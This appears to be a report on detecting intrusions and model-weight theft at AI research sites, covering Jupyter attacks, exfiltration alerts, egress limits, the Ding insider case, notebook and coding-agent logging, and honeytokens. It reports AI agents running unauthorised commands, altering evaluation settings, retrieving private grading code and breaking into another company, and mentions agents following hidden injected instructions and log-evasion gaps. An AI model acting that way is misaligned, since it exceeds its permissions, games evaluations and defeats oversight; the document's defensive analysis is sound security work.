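Aqua Security, which sells protection for containers, has also used decoys to study attacks on Jupyter. In 2022 it described an intruder who entered a notebook server with no login protection and ran ransomware written in Python. The ransomware encrypted files, then deleted itself. Aqua found no ransom note, possibly because the attack ended early or the intruder was only experimenting.

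On a working server, the owner would have noticed the damage as soon as somebody tried to open a file. By then the program would have been gone, and a process record might have shown only that Python had run. A log of the code in the cells or terminal could have preserved the program. File events could have given an earlier warning, since few research scripts rewrite every file in a directory and remove the originals. A script that converts a dataset to another format may look similar, though.

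The signs were less obvious in a case Aqua published in 2024, in which intruders used open JupyterLab servers to capture live sports broadcasts and stream them illegally. They downloaded ffmpeg, an ordinary program for converting and streaming video, which antivirus software would not normally block because it isn't malicious. Aqua found the scheme by examining which programs had started on its decoy servers together with the network traffic the servers sent.

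This would be harder on a machine-learning server, because researchers use ffmpeg to prepare video and audio datasets, so the process record would look much the same for legitimate work and an intrusion. The network record would show the intruder's video going to a streaming service for hours, whereas a job that prepares a dataset normally reads and writes files on the group's own storage. Neither record would be enough alone, and many groups keep them in separate systems that nobody searches together.

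### NVIDIA's Brev and OpenAI's own agents

NVIDIA's Brev gives developers access to GPU machines in the cloud. In its 2026 breach, unauthorised activity lasted 16 days. Defenders had far more time than in any of the marimo cases, but investigating such a long intrusion depends on how long the organisation keeps its records.

If a research group discovered a similar intrusion on its sixteenth day, an EDR service that kept telemetry for 7 days (the short end of vendors' usual defaults) would have lost the first nine days of activity. A service that kept it for 14 days would still have lost the first two, which probably include the entry. The group could then see what the intruder was doing at the end but might not learn how the intruder got in or which credentials to replace. If the group had exported the telemetry to its own storage and kept it for a few months, it would have records of the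 whole period.

On July 19, 2026, five of OpenAI's own AI agents used the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers without authorisation, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026). They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private code used for grading. It is unclear what first alerted OpenAI.

Defenders have a better chance of finding such activity if they look for agent processes that open files or settings their tasks don't require. To do this, they need separate accounts for the agents and a record of each agent's task. A rule that detects outsiders would work poorly, because an agent that belongs to the organisation already has an approved place to run.

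In a separate event that month, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces the break-in from two entry points through the company's systems. The company's staff used GLM 5.2, an open-source language model, to help investigate.

### What the public cases leave out

In the marimo and supercomputer cases, the intruders soon relied on valid credentials, and after that the most useful records were often on a different system from the one they had entered. The cloud provider had a record of the stolen key in use, the gateway had the SSH logins, and another university had the account an intruder had connected from. An EDR sensor on the notebook server could have recorded the theft of a key but not what the intruder did with it on other systems.

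The decoys are open to the whole internet, so they mostly catch people and programs that scan for any vulnerable server. Somebody who wants the weights of one laboratory's model may instead start with a researcher's stolen SSH key and never touch a decoy. The 2020 intrusions are closer to that situation, but the least information is available about how anyone noticed them.

An intrusion at a working site becomes public only if somebody notices it and then decides to talk about it. Some kinds are much easier to notice than others. A miner slows other people's jobs and uses electricity, and even the SANSAR intruders, who falsified a host's GPU readings, couldn't change what a power meter would show. Morin cites estimates that stolen access to hosted AI models could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, which the victim will notice on the bill. Ransomware attackers tell the victim about the intrusion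 because they want to be paid. Morin describes an AI agent that encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries on a company's server and left a payment demand.

Copying a checkpoint leaves the original file in place and working, and the transfer may take less time than a researcher's normal backup. The April intruder on marimo also left the settings file unchanged and installed nothing. The owner of a real server could have found the intrusion only from a record of the file being opened or the keys being used.

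Suppose, using invented numbers, that research groups suffer 50 mining intrusions and 50 data thefts in a year, and notice 60 per cent of the mining and 10 per cent of the thefts. They would know of 30 mining cases and 5 thefts, so mining would make up 86 per cent of the known cases but only half of all cases. A group that set its priorities from the known cases would put most of its effort into the intrusions it was already likely to notice.

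Nobody knows what percentage of intrusions defenders detect, and published cases can't show it, because undetected intrusions aren't counted. A planned red-team exercise can measure this on a small scale, because the red team can compare a full list of its actions with what the defenders found.

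## Can bulk copying be told from ordinary data movement?

A stolen checkpoint usually leaves over a network, and many network operators keep at least a rough record of how much data each machine sent and where. Defenders can often find a very large copy in those records, but showing that it was theft is harder because research sites also move files of that size for legitimate reasons. The amount of data sent doesn't help detect the theft of something as small as a password or a page of design notes.

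### What normally moves at a research site

Datasets mostly come in, from public repositories, laboratory instruments or other universities, and several terabytes may arrive in one night. Checkpoints mostly move inside the organisation, between the training cluster and the storage system. Their size depends on the number of parameters and the bytes used for each, so a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). A checkpoint saved during training can be several times larger than the weights alone, because it also holds the data needed to resume training. Results go out to collaborators, and may range from a few charts to a whole processed dataset or a finished model.

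The direction of a transfer is a useful first clue. A workstation normally receives much more than it sends, so a day on which it sends 300 gigabytes (GB) to the internet is worth investigating. Direction is less helpful for storage servers and backup systems, which send large amounts all the time.

A checkpoint sent to a partner university can have the same size, direction and transfer tool as a stolen one. Somebody approved the first transfer, but network equipment doesn't record that approval. A group therefore needs its own list of approved transfers, with each transfer's owner, source and destination machines, expected size and end date.

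### What each log reveals

| Record | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record from a router or switch | Addresses and ports at both ends, times, amount of data | User, file name, contents |
| Web proxy log | Name of the site, amount of data, and the user if the proxy requires a login | The file, and whose account on the site received it |
| Storage access log | Account, file, and the machine that read it | Where the data went next |
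| Host telemetry | Process, account, files opened, connections made | Contents, and often the amount sent |

Suppose the storage log shows that Ana's account used a GPU machine to read a 1 TB checkpoint at 2:00, and a flow record shows that this machine began sending about 1 TB to an outside address at 2:20. Together, these records suggest that someone sent the checkpoint to that address. If Ben was also logged in, the defenders need host telemetry to find out whose process made the connection. The match is also weaker if the copy sits on the machine's local disk for a week before anyone sends it, because only the size then links the two records.

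The storage logs needed to identify bulk copying are often missing. Cloud storage services commonly don't log individual reads until the customer asks, and an ordinary Linux file server may not log them at all. Administrators can start by logging reads in the directories that hold checkpoints. Network flow records are easier to get, and a switch can count remote direct memory access transfers, which a sensor on the host can miss.

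Flow records have gaps too. Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000. At that rate, a 1 TB transfer in standard 1,500-byte packets would have about 670,000 of its 670 million packets sampled, enough to estimate its size accurately. A connection of 20 packets, enough to send an SSH key, would have about a 2 per cent chance of appearing. Records can also be late. The network monitor Zeek normally writes its main record of a connection when the connection ends, so one that stays open for a month may not appear in that log until it closes. A script that reports long connections while they are still open fixes this.

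Encryption hides a file's name and contents but leaves its size about the same, so volume is one of the few things a network monitor can still measure reliably.

Encryption causes more trouble for data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing data for confidential material. On the network, this software can't recognise a document inside an encrypted connection unless a proxy decrypts the traffic first, which also exposes passwords and private browsing to whoever runs the proxy. Without decryption, a proxy can record that someone uploaded 2 GB to a popular cloud storage site, but the site's name is often the same for the group's approved account and an employee's personal one.

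### One file, copied quickly or slowly

In this invented example, an organisation raises an alert when a machine sends more than 200 GB to the internet in a day, and someone copies out a 1 TB checkpoint. A connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) can carry the file's 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The copy would easily exceed the limit, but the alert would probably come after the file had gone.

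Spread evenly over 30 days, the same file amounts to about 33 GB a day, or 3 megabits per second (Mbit/s), roughly the traffic of a video call. The daily total stays far below the 200 GB alert threshold. A daily alert at *T* detects an evenly spread copy of size *S* only if the copy takes fewer than *S*/*T* days, which is five days here.

A cumulative total closes much of this gap. Suppose the organisation also adds up what each user sends from each source to each destination over the past 30 days, and raises an alert at 500 GB. The slow copy would reach that total after 15 days, with half the file still uncopied. Half a set of weights is worth much less than the whole, so an alert then can still prevent most of the damage.

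| Transfer | Busiest day | 30-day total | Daily alert at 200 GB | 30-day alert at 500 GB |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Checkpoint copied in 13 minutes | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint copied over 30 days | 33 GB | 1,000 GB | No | Yes |
| Nightly backup to another site | 40 GB | 1,200 GB | No | Yes |
| Weekly checkpoint for a partner university | 150 GB | 600 GB | No | Yes |
| Dataset sent once to a collaborator | 300 GB | 300 GB | Yes | No |
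| One SSH key | 3 kilobytes | 3 kilobytes | No | No |

The two alerts also raise false alarms for different people. The daily alert flags the collaborator's dataset, a one-time transfer that nobody could have listed long in advance. The cumulative alert flags the backup and the partner's checkpoints, which are easy to approve once because they repeat on a schedule. An approval should cover only the expected source, destination and amount, so it doesn't exempt everything the backup account sends. Because thefts are so rare, most of the remaining alerts will still come from harmless transfers.

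The choice of what to add up matters as much as the threshold. Keeping a separate total for each combination of user, source and destination avoids lumping together unrelated small transfers, but it splits up a copy that uses several accounts or outside addresses. A single total for the checkpoint server would include the whole copy, but also everyone's approved transfers, so it needs a higher threshold. Totals by user also require storage logs or host telemetry, because flow records don't contain usernames.

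A 30-day total with a 500 GB threshold detects copying of this file at an even rate over up to 60 days, and a 90-day total would detect even slower copying. The organisation has to keep its flow records, or at least daily sums of them, for as long as its longest window.

### Fast lanes for large transfers

Many universities and laboratories send their largest transfers around the ordinary firewall. The usual design is the Science DMZ, which engineers at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, developed. (A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is a part of a network that stands between the inside and the internet.)

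The reason is that firewalls can slow large transfers. An office firewall handles thousands of small connections well, but a single research transfer can send bursts of packets that overflow the firewall's memory, so it drops a few. TCP, the protocol that carries most transfers, treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and slows down. For older versions of TCP, the highest speed is roughly *M*/(*R*√*p*), where *M* is the amount of data in a packet, *R* is the time for a round trip and *p* is the share of packets lost. With 1,460 bytes in each packet, a round trip of 80 milliseconds and one packet lost in 10,000, this gives about 15 Mbit/s, however fast the cable is. The 1 TB file would then take more than six days instead of 13 minutes. Newer versions of TCP slow down less when packets are lost, but losses still affect long-distance transfers.

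A Science DMZ puts a few dedicated machines, called data transfer nodes, near the site's external network connection. They run little besides transfer software, so nobody reads email or browses the web on them. Routers there block traffic unless its addresses and ports are on an approved list, but they don't examine each connection as an office firewall does. A monitor such as Zeek usually receives a copy of the traffic, so it doesn't slow the traffic down.

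A monitor on a 100 Gbit/s link may not be able to examine every packet. Some sites therefore have it inspect the start of each connection and, if the connection is very large, signal the switch to stop copying the rest. The monitor still receives the opening packets, which contain the addresses and ports and often reveal the transfer tool. Skipping the rest loses little when the transfer is encrypted, since the monitor couldn't have read the later data anyway.

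The monitor's figure for the size of the transfer can be even less accurate. Some sites let the closing packets through so that the monitor can work out the total from TCP's sequence numbers, which count the bytes sent. But these numbers start again after about 4.3 GB, which would happen more than 230 times during a 1 TB transfer. A monitor that has seen only the beginning and the end can't tell how many times they restarted. Volume alerts should therefore use the router's flow records, which still cover the whole transfer.

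The transfer nodes' own logs are better still. Good transfer software records the account, the files, their sizes and the remote endpoint, which is nearly everything a flow record lacks. These logs should go to the central log store.

A Science DMZ can make data theft easier to notice. If all approved bulk transfers go through four known transfer nodes, a 300 GB transfer from a laptop on the office network stands out. But the nodes become more attractive to intruders because they have a fast connection and access to shared storage. A site should limit who can log in to them and which directories they can read.

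### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Limiting outbound bandwidth slows a transfer even if nobody sees an alert. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on egress bandwidth, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where model weights are kept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced these controls in May 2025 along with other stricter security measures. Most of the other measures followed established practice elsewhere, but the company called the bandwidth controls experimental.

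Anthropic's main argument is that model weights are so large that a low enough limit on the rate of outgoing data makes them slow to copy, which gives the security team more chances to notice unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic expected to lower its limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. The work had already had a second benefit, because the company had to learn which data normally left its systems before it could restrict them. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation in case it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

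The arithmetic in the first argument is sound. A file of size *S* takes at least *S*/*r* to leave through a connection limited to rate *r*. With invented limits, the 1 TB file needs 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s and about nine days at 10 Mbit/s. A team that takes two days to discover an intruder would lose the whole file at the first limit and about a fifth of it at the second.

A rate limit gives less protection in practice because weights often remain useful at lower precision. At four bits per parameter, the same model fills only 250 GB, which takes 2.3 days to copy at 10 Mbit/s. Defenders should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful copy of a model, not on the stored file. A limit also doesn't stop a copy that runs below it. The 30-day copy in the earlier illustration needs only 3 Mbit/s, so it would pass under either limit, and only a cumulative total would reveal it.

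A transfer limit must also leave enough capacity for legitimate traffic. A service that sends 1,000 answers a second, each of 5 kilobytes, needs 40 Mbit/s, enough to carry 1 TB in a little over two days. To hold other traffic to a lower rate, the operator would need to send the answers over a separate connection with its own checks. A research group that sends 150 GB of checkpoints to a partner each week has even less room for a strict limit. Such a limit is better suited to systems that answer questions using finished weights than to a cluster where people train and exchange models.

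Anthropic paired the limits with a rule that anyone who needs access to weights must give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Flow logs don't show who had permission, but the approval records do, so an investigator who finds a large transfer can check whether anyone was approved to handle the weights at that time.

Anthropic's later publications leave the current state of its egress limits unclear. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its shorter announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving them. It has since published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of security and safety goals, which doesn't mention egress limits by name, though the public version is redacted, partly to avoid informing attackers. In the roadmap, Anthropic does promise protections at least as rigorous as those in place in February 2026.

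In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But by October 19 it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much those practices would slow people down, and it planned to run some systems that answer users' requests in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on equally strict physical security.

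### Small secrets

None of these measures protects small amounts of data. A 3-kilobyte SSH key passes through a 3 Mbit/s limit in 8 milliseconds, and 5 megabytes of training code takes about 13 seconds. An idea for a better training method may fit on one page. Any limit low enough to delay these transfers noticeably would also stop ordinary email.

A thief can also get around a limit on copying large files by stealing a key, which is small enough to pass under the limit. If the key opens a second copy of the weights in a partner's storage or an old backup, the thief can take that copy without using the limited connection. An organisation has to apply the same limits wherever it keeps a copy, and record each use of the keys that open those copies.

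For small secrets, defenders need to watch access and destination rather than volume. They can log who opens a key file, make credentials expire quickly, and raise an alert when a confidential document goes to an account the organisation doesn't control. These methods work best against somebody who has no reason to read the file. An employee who opens confidential documents for work every day is much harder to detect.

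### Linwei Ding's copying at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and had permission to read confidential documents about its AI supercomputers because he worked on their software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files with confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files covered chip designs and the software that manages thousands of chips. The indictment's account of the stolen secrets doesn't mention model weights.

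Google ran a data loss prevention system that logged certain transfers, and it also logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Even so, Ding's uploads continued for almost a year without anyone stopping him.

Part of the reason, the indictment alleges, is that Ding first copied the files' contents into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those instead of the originals, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A system that looks for the names or fingerprints of known confidential files would not recognize the new documents. It would have to examine the text itself, on the laptop or after decryption. The destination may not have made the uploads easier to detect either, since an upload to Google's cloud probably looks more ordinary inside Google than it would at another company.

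The theft almost certainly involved too little data to stand out by volume. If the files averaged 2 MB, an invented figure, they totaled about 2 GB, or 6 MB a day, far too little to trigger either alert in the 1 TB illustration. Counting documents by user and destination would have been more likely to reveal the theft, because few employees have a reason to send hundreds of work files to one personal account. To do this, Google would have had to distinguish personal accounts from business ones in its logs and accept some alerts about harmless copying, such as employees saving their payslips.

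Google did detect a later upload, on December 2, 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account while he was in China. It is unclear why Google detected this upload and not the earlier ones. His location may not explain it, because he had spent almost five months in China during the first series of uploads. Six days after the December upload, he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files.

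The indictment describes no search of his earlier activity until about December 29, when Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a new company. Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. By then he had resigned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, which summarises the trial evidence, adds that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after he signed the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. Google's workplace sensors would probably not have recorded that download, because it went from a personal account to a personal machine.

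Google therefore already had the telemetry, but lacked an alert or a reason to look at it. It could look back 19 months to the first upload only because it still had the records. An organisation that kept its logs for only one year would have lost the records of the first seven months of uploads. Three weeks also passed between the interview and the search. When defenders confirm one unauthorised upload, they should search that person's whole transfer history the same day, whatever explanation the person gives.

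Ding's badge records were misleading because a colleague had scanned his badge at his US office on three days in December when Ding was in China. Google discovered this from camera footage. A badge log identifies the badge and a login record identifies the account, but someone other than the owner may have used either.

The account of how Google found the uploads comes mainly from the indictment, which contains allegations. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret verdict stand. On September 1 Ding was sentenced to one day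 less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He was appealing as of October 19, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Anthropic's 2025 measures covered employees without access to the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, so they would not have been designed for somebody in Ding's position. Under its roadmap, the company now aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. That could catch copying that a bandwidth limit can't, if the software can tell an engineer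 collecting documents for a rival from one reading them for work.

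## Which logs separate malicious use from research use?

An intruder and a researcher can leave the same entry in any one log, so an investigator usually has to combine several. Together, the logs need to show who acted, through which session and job, what code ran, what it touched, where data went, and whether anyone expected the work. They are much more trustworthy if the account under investigation can't change them, but several convenient ways of logging notebook code let that account edit the logs.

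### The same download by two people

Suppose a cell in Ana's notebook uses curl to download a script called prepare.sh from Hugging Face and then runs it. In the first case Ana wrote the cell, and in the second someone with her password did. The table combines the log records for each case, and the details are invented.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Ana | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
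| Who acted? | Hub login record | Ana's account, from her office | Ana's account, from an address it had never used |
| Which session and job? | Hub's server record, request log, scheduler | The server she started at 9:02, no batch job | The same server, through a new connection at 14:02, no batch job |
| What code ran? | Code log | The cell fetches prepare.sh and runs it | The cell fetches prepare.sh and runs it |
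| What did it touch? | File events from the sensor | The project's dataset | The dataset, Ana's SSH key and a file of cloud keys |
| Where did data go? | Connection and flow records | 40 MB in from Hugging Face | 40 MB in from Hugging Face, then 6 KB out to an unfamiliar server |
| Was it expected? | Project files, approvals, Ana herself | The project's instructions name the script | Nothing mentions the script, and Ana was teaching |

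The code log is identical in both cases because it contains the cell but not the script that the cell downloaded. The file and network records separate the two cases best, although neither is conclusive. Ana might be travelling, and a harmless script might use her SSH key to fetch a private code repository. But a login from an unfamiliar address, access to a file of cloud keys and an unexplained upload, all within a few minutes, are good reason to phone her. If the intruder had taken over Ana's own laptop, the login would look normal and the investigator would have to rely on the later rows.

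No sensor records whether work was expected, so the last row takes preparation. A group can keep the list of approved transfers described earlier, along with a record of each project's data directories and usual software sources.

To join two records, an analyst needs a detail that appears in both. The username links the login to the notebook server, and the hub's start record links the server to a process or container. The sensor's process records can then show that curl descended from Ana's notebook kernel, and the address, port and time link curl's connection to the flow record.

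The link between a cell and a process is weaker because the cell's text doesn't contain a process number. The standard Python kernel normally runs one cell at a time, so the analyst can look for the cell that was running when curl started. If the cell ran from 14:10:03 to 14:10:41 and curl started at 14:10:04, the match is probably right. It could be wrong if an earlier cell left a task running in the background, or if the clocks on the hub and the compute machine differed by half a minute. All the machines should set their clocks from the same source.

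### How NERSC recorded SSH sessions

SSH encryption similarly stopped NERSC's security staff from seeing what users typed, so the centre modified the SSH server, where the traffic is decrypted. Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* describes the modified server, which by 2011 had run for nearly three years on about 350 machines.

The modified SSH server records logins, new sessions, requests to forward network ports, the user's keystrokes and the machine's replies. It sends each event to a separate computer, where the network monitor Bro (since renamed Zeek) applies the centre's rules. Some rules raise an alert on a single command or piece of text, while others look for several that are suspicious only in combination. Staff can write a new rule without changing the server and test it on recorded sessions.

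Standard SSH servers don't keep this record, so a site has to install and maintain the modified version. With it, a set of 13 remote commands took 0.6 per cent longer, and copying files took no measurable extra time. To limit the volume of data, the server normally keeps only the first 15 lines or 64 kilobytes of output after each thing the user types. Long compiler output, for example, has almost no security value.

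The system had exposed about three dozen stolen accounts since 2009, or very roughly one for every 1.5 million logins, given that NERSC's machines had about 52,000 logins a day. In one case, the user had the same password at NERSC and at another site that intruders had broken into. The intruder downloaded a program, compiled it and ran it in a failed attempt to gain administrator rights. Process records would have shown a download tool and a compiler, both of which scientists use every day. The recorded session also contained the program's output, which included a message that it was attacking the Linux kernel.

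In another case, two intruders shared a terminal and typed messages to each other about what to try next. Investigators learned more about the intruders' skill from these messages than they would have from most other logs. The intruders reached 19 machines but never gained administrator rights. Campbell concedes that there was no control group and that the results are closer to anecdote than to a test, so they can't show how many stolen accounts the system missed.

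The recording happens in the SSH server, which ordinary users don't control, so they can't easily interfere with it, but an intruder with administrator rights could replace the server. The record can also have gaps, because NERSC chose to lose security data rather than interrupt users if the analysis system failed.

The recording shows the command that started a script but may not show the script's contents. *iSSH v. Auditd* (2012), a comparison at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that the recording also couldn't show whether someone had edited, moved or copied files. Linux's audit system could, but it produced many false alarms and enough data to overfill directories. The two complement each other, and Campbell's *Looking for Ghosts in the Machine* (2015) considers both as ways to cover activity that network monitoring misses. Neither receives the text of a notebook cell, which travels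 through the browser.

### Recording notebook cells

The structured events described in JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry*, which are off by default, help to join records but contain no code.

In *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel* (Hussein, 2017), a user asked for a log of all executed code, and the Jupyter developer Thomas Kluyver replied that no setting existed for this. He suggested connecting a second program to the notebook kernel, which should broadcast each cell it receives. This requires little new software, but it relies on the same process that runs the suspect code to send the broadcast.

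It is safer to record a cell before it reaches the kernel, because the log will then include the cell even if it crashes the kernel. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) describes DataInquirer, a research tool that saves the code to disk before passing it on. The log stays small because it leaves out the data and other variables in the kernel's memory, but an investigator therefore can't see what the code was working on. DataInquirer was built to study how data scientists work, and its first version assumes one user per notebook, so a shared hub would need to add reliable usernames.

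Recording the cell early doesn't help if the user can edit the log afterwards. On a default hub, the notebook server and the kernel both run under the user's account, so a cell can change the server's code or log files. A reply in *Audit user activity* (2023), a Jupyter forum thread, makes this point and recommends recording at the operating system level and not giving users administrator rights.

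That advice is right about commands that start other programs, but system calls don't contain the cell's text. A hub can record that text outside the user's account by placing the kind of network monitor described earlier between its proxy and the notebook servers. The monitor needs its own account and must send its log elsewhere. It would miss code that a cell downloads or creates while running, so defenders still need the sensor's records.

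Another administrator in the thread found that the host's audit log recorded commands run in containers but not the containers' names. Sysdig's monitoring tool supplied the names and recorded commands from terminals, but the administrator couldn't find shell commands started from notebook cells. Nobody in the thread established why. A group that installs such a tool should run a harmless command from a terminal and from a cell, and check that both appear.

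### Python's audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python can report some of what happens inside its own process through audit hooks, which *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed. Audit hooks are functions that Python calls when it reaches certain points in its code, passing each one the name and details of the event. A hook can write a log entry, stop the operation or end the program.

Python's audit events cover compiling and running code, importing modules, opening files and making network connections. They could supply much of the detail missing from a process record that contains only "python". If a cell uses Python's own download function and then runs the result, a hook could record the web address, the connection and the code as Python compiles it. Another event fires when Python loads objects from a pickle file, which can run code on loading and is a common format for saved models. The hook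 would not record calculations on data already in memory, and it might miss what a library written in another language does.

Python attaches no hooks by default. In Dower's tests without hooks, most benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before, so having the feature available has almost no effect on speed. The proposal includes no measurements with hooks attached, when the slowdown depends on what each hook does. A hook that logs every file would greatly slow a script that opens a million images.

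An administrator can add a hook in Python with one line. This is adequate for debugging but not for catching an intruder, because the hook runs in the same process and with the same rights as the intruder's code. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* warns that malicious code can easily disable hooks added this way. It advises adding security hooks in C before Python starts, and removing modules that let code change memory directly. Removing those modules is hard on a research machine because common machine-learning libraries use them.

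Even a well-protected hook covers only the copy of Python that contains it. Researchers routinely create environments with their own copies, which would have no hook. Hub administrators can include the hook in the standard image and use process records to find notebook kernels that run another copy. Most of these kernels will be harmless, so finding them is more useful for measuring the hook's coverage than for raising alerts.

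Dower's *PEP 551* (2017) is a companion guide, since withdrawn, that recommends a restricted version of Python for production machines. Researchers need most of the flexibility that the restricted version removes, but the guide's advice on logs is still useful. Dower suggests collecting as many events as possible, copying them off the machine quickly and looking for events missing from their usual sequence. For example, the restricted version always compiles modules afresh, so an import event is usually followed by a compile event, and a missing compile event might mean that somebody has interfered with the log. Ordinary Python often reuses saved compiled code, so this check would raise constant false alarms on a research machine.

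For sites that need less detail, *Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer* (Thomas, Stephey and colleagues, 2021) describes a NERSC tool built to measure usage. It records which Python modules a job imports, along with other information about the job. A list of imports can't show theft, but it could help an analyst check whether a supposed training job loaded any machine-learning software.

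### Databricks' notebook logs

Databricks, which runs notebooks and data processing as a cloud service, already offers a log of executed cells. According to Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs*, the feature is off by default, but a workspace administrator can switch it on. Each entry records the cell's text, the notebook's identifier, the running time and whether the cell succeeded. Cells run by a scheduled job produce a separate event type with the job's identifier, so an analyst can distinguish them from interactive work.

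Databricks writes these records itself, so code in a cell should have no direct way to edit them. An intruder with a workspace administrator's account could turn the feature off, but Databricks logs that change too. An alert on that change would produce few false alarms because administrators rarely have a reason to turn the feature off.

A log of single cells can still be hard to interpret because related actions may be in different cells. In *Monitoring Notebook Command Logs With Static Analysis Tools*, Fiorito describes a user who reads a password in one cell and prints it in another, which a text search wouldn't connect. Fiorito groups the cells into sessions, which start when a notebook connects to a computing cluster and end when it disconnects or the cluster shuts down. A program called Pysa then traces the password through the code. The method is meant to find careless handling of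 credentials, and Fiorito gives no false positive rate. Grouping cells into sessions would also help an investigator reconstruct an intrusion, particularly if somebody had since changed or deleted the notebook.

### Separating a person's commands from an agent's

If Ana uses a coding agent, her account may run commands she never typed, so the joined record needs another field. The agent's own log can often supply it. Elastic Security Labs describes how Elastic's security team collects these logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

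Claude Code can export five types of event: user prompts, decisions to allow a tool, tool results, requests to the AI model, and errors in those requests. Each event includes the user's email address, a session identifier and a number that increases through the session. Decision events show whether a setting allowed the action automatically, the user accepted it once, or the user had chosen to always allow that tool.

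Suppose the agent's log contains a prompt from Ana at 14:10:02 asking it to repair a data loader, then an automatically approved curl command at 14:10:05. The sensor records curl starting under Ana's account at 14:10:06 as a descendant of the agent, so the analyst can reasonably attribute the command to the agent. If curl runs again at 14:25 with a different parent process and no matching event in the agent's log, Ana or somebody else probably started it another way.

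The log is much less useful with its default settings. Exporting is off by default, and once somebody enables it, Claude Code still omits prompt text and tool details. Elastic turns on both of these. Without the tool details, an analyst can see that the agent used its command-line tool but has to guess which process it started. Elastic suggests matching the two sources by time and machine, which becomes unreliable when an agent runs several commands a second. Also comparing the command's text and parent process should make the matching much more reliable.

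A prompt shows what the user asked for but not why the agent chose a particular command, so Elastic goes too far in saying that the combined records provide the agent's intent as well as its effects. This matters when a document or web page contains hidden instructions that the agent treats as its user's. The log might then show only that Ana asked for a summary and the agent then opened her cloud keys. Wake, in *Investigating AI Tools and Modern Linux Intrusions*, recommends tracing such an instruction to its effect on the machine. Investigators may need the document itself to do this. They should also preserve the agent's configuration and plugin list, which show what it was permitted to do.

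An agent usually runs with its user's rights, so its log has the same weakness as a notebook server's log. Organisations can deploy settings that users can't override, although someone with administrator rights on a workstation might be able to alter them. Elastic's example settings also contain a shared token for sending events to the collector. Anyone who obtained it could probably send false events, so a separate token for each user or machine would be safer. The sensor's process records provide an independent check on the agent's log, and a jump in the session's event numbering shows that events are missing.

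Exports can fail for ordinary reasons too. Elastic warns that another Anthropic product, Cowork, sends nothing and reports no error if its sandbox can't reach the collector. Datalayer's software, which lets AI assistants operate Jupyter notebooks, logs an error whenever it fails to save an audit record. Its documentation explains that a lost record would otherwise look like no activity, so nobody would investigate.

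Elastic's account explains how to collect the data, but it doesn't report how many attacks the resulting rules detected or how many false alarms they raised. An intruder can also run their own agent, which would send the organisation no logs. At present, the logs mainly help analysts explain harmless agent activity faster, so they can spend more time on the rest.

### Honeytokens

Most of these logs help an analyst understand an alert, but the analyst first needs an alert that points to the right session. A honeytoken can provide one with few false alarms. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines a honeytoken as data whose only purpose is to alert its owner when someone accesses it. A common form is a realistic cloud key for an account with no access to anything. The guide also suggests planting false entries in the settings that list which services an AI agent can reach.

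Honeytokens avoid much of the base rate problem because ordinary work doesn't involve them. In the earlier example of a million sessions a year, 10 of them malicious, if three intruders try the planted key and two researchers try it by mistake, the organisation gets five alerts, three of them true. The detection rate is only 30 per cent, but 60 per cent of alerts are true, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the detector that caught nearly every intruder. Doubling the number of ordinary downloads would add no false alerts, because downloading a file doesn't use the key.

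Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, discovered a real intrusion this way. Its *Grafana security update* (2025) says the first alerts came on April 26, when someone triggered one of the thousands of planted tokens in the company's code and systems. A recently enabled automation on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, had exposed a limited number of real access tokens. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens*, the intruder copied the stored secrets and ran TruffleHog, a tool that checks whether stolen keys work. When TruffleHog tested a planted Amazon key, the security team immediately received a message.

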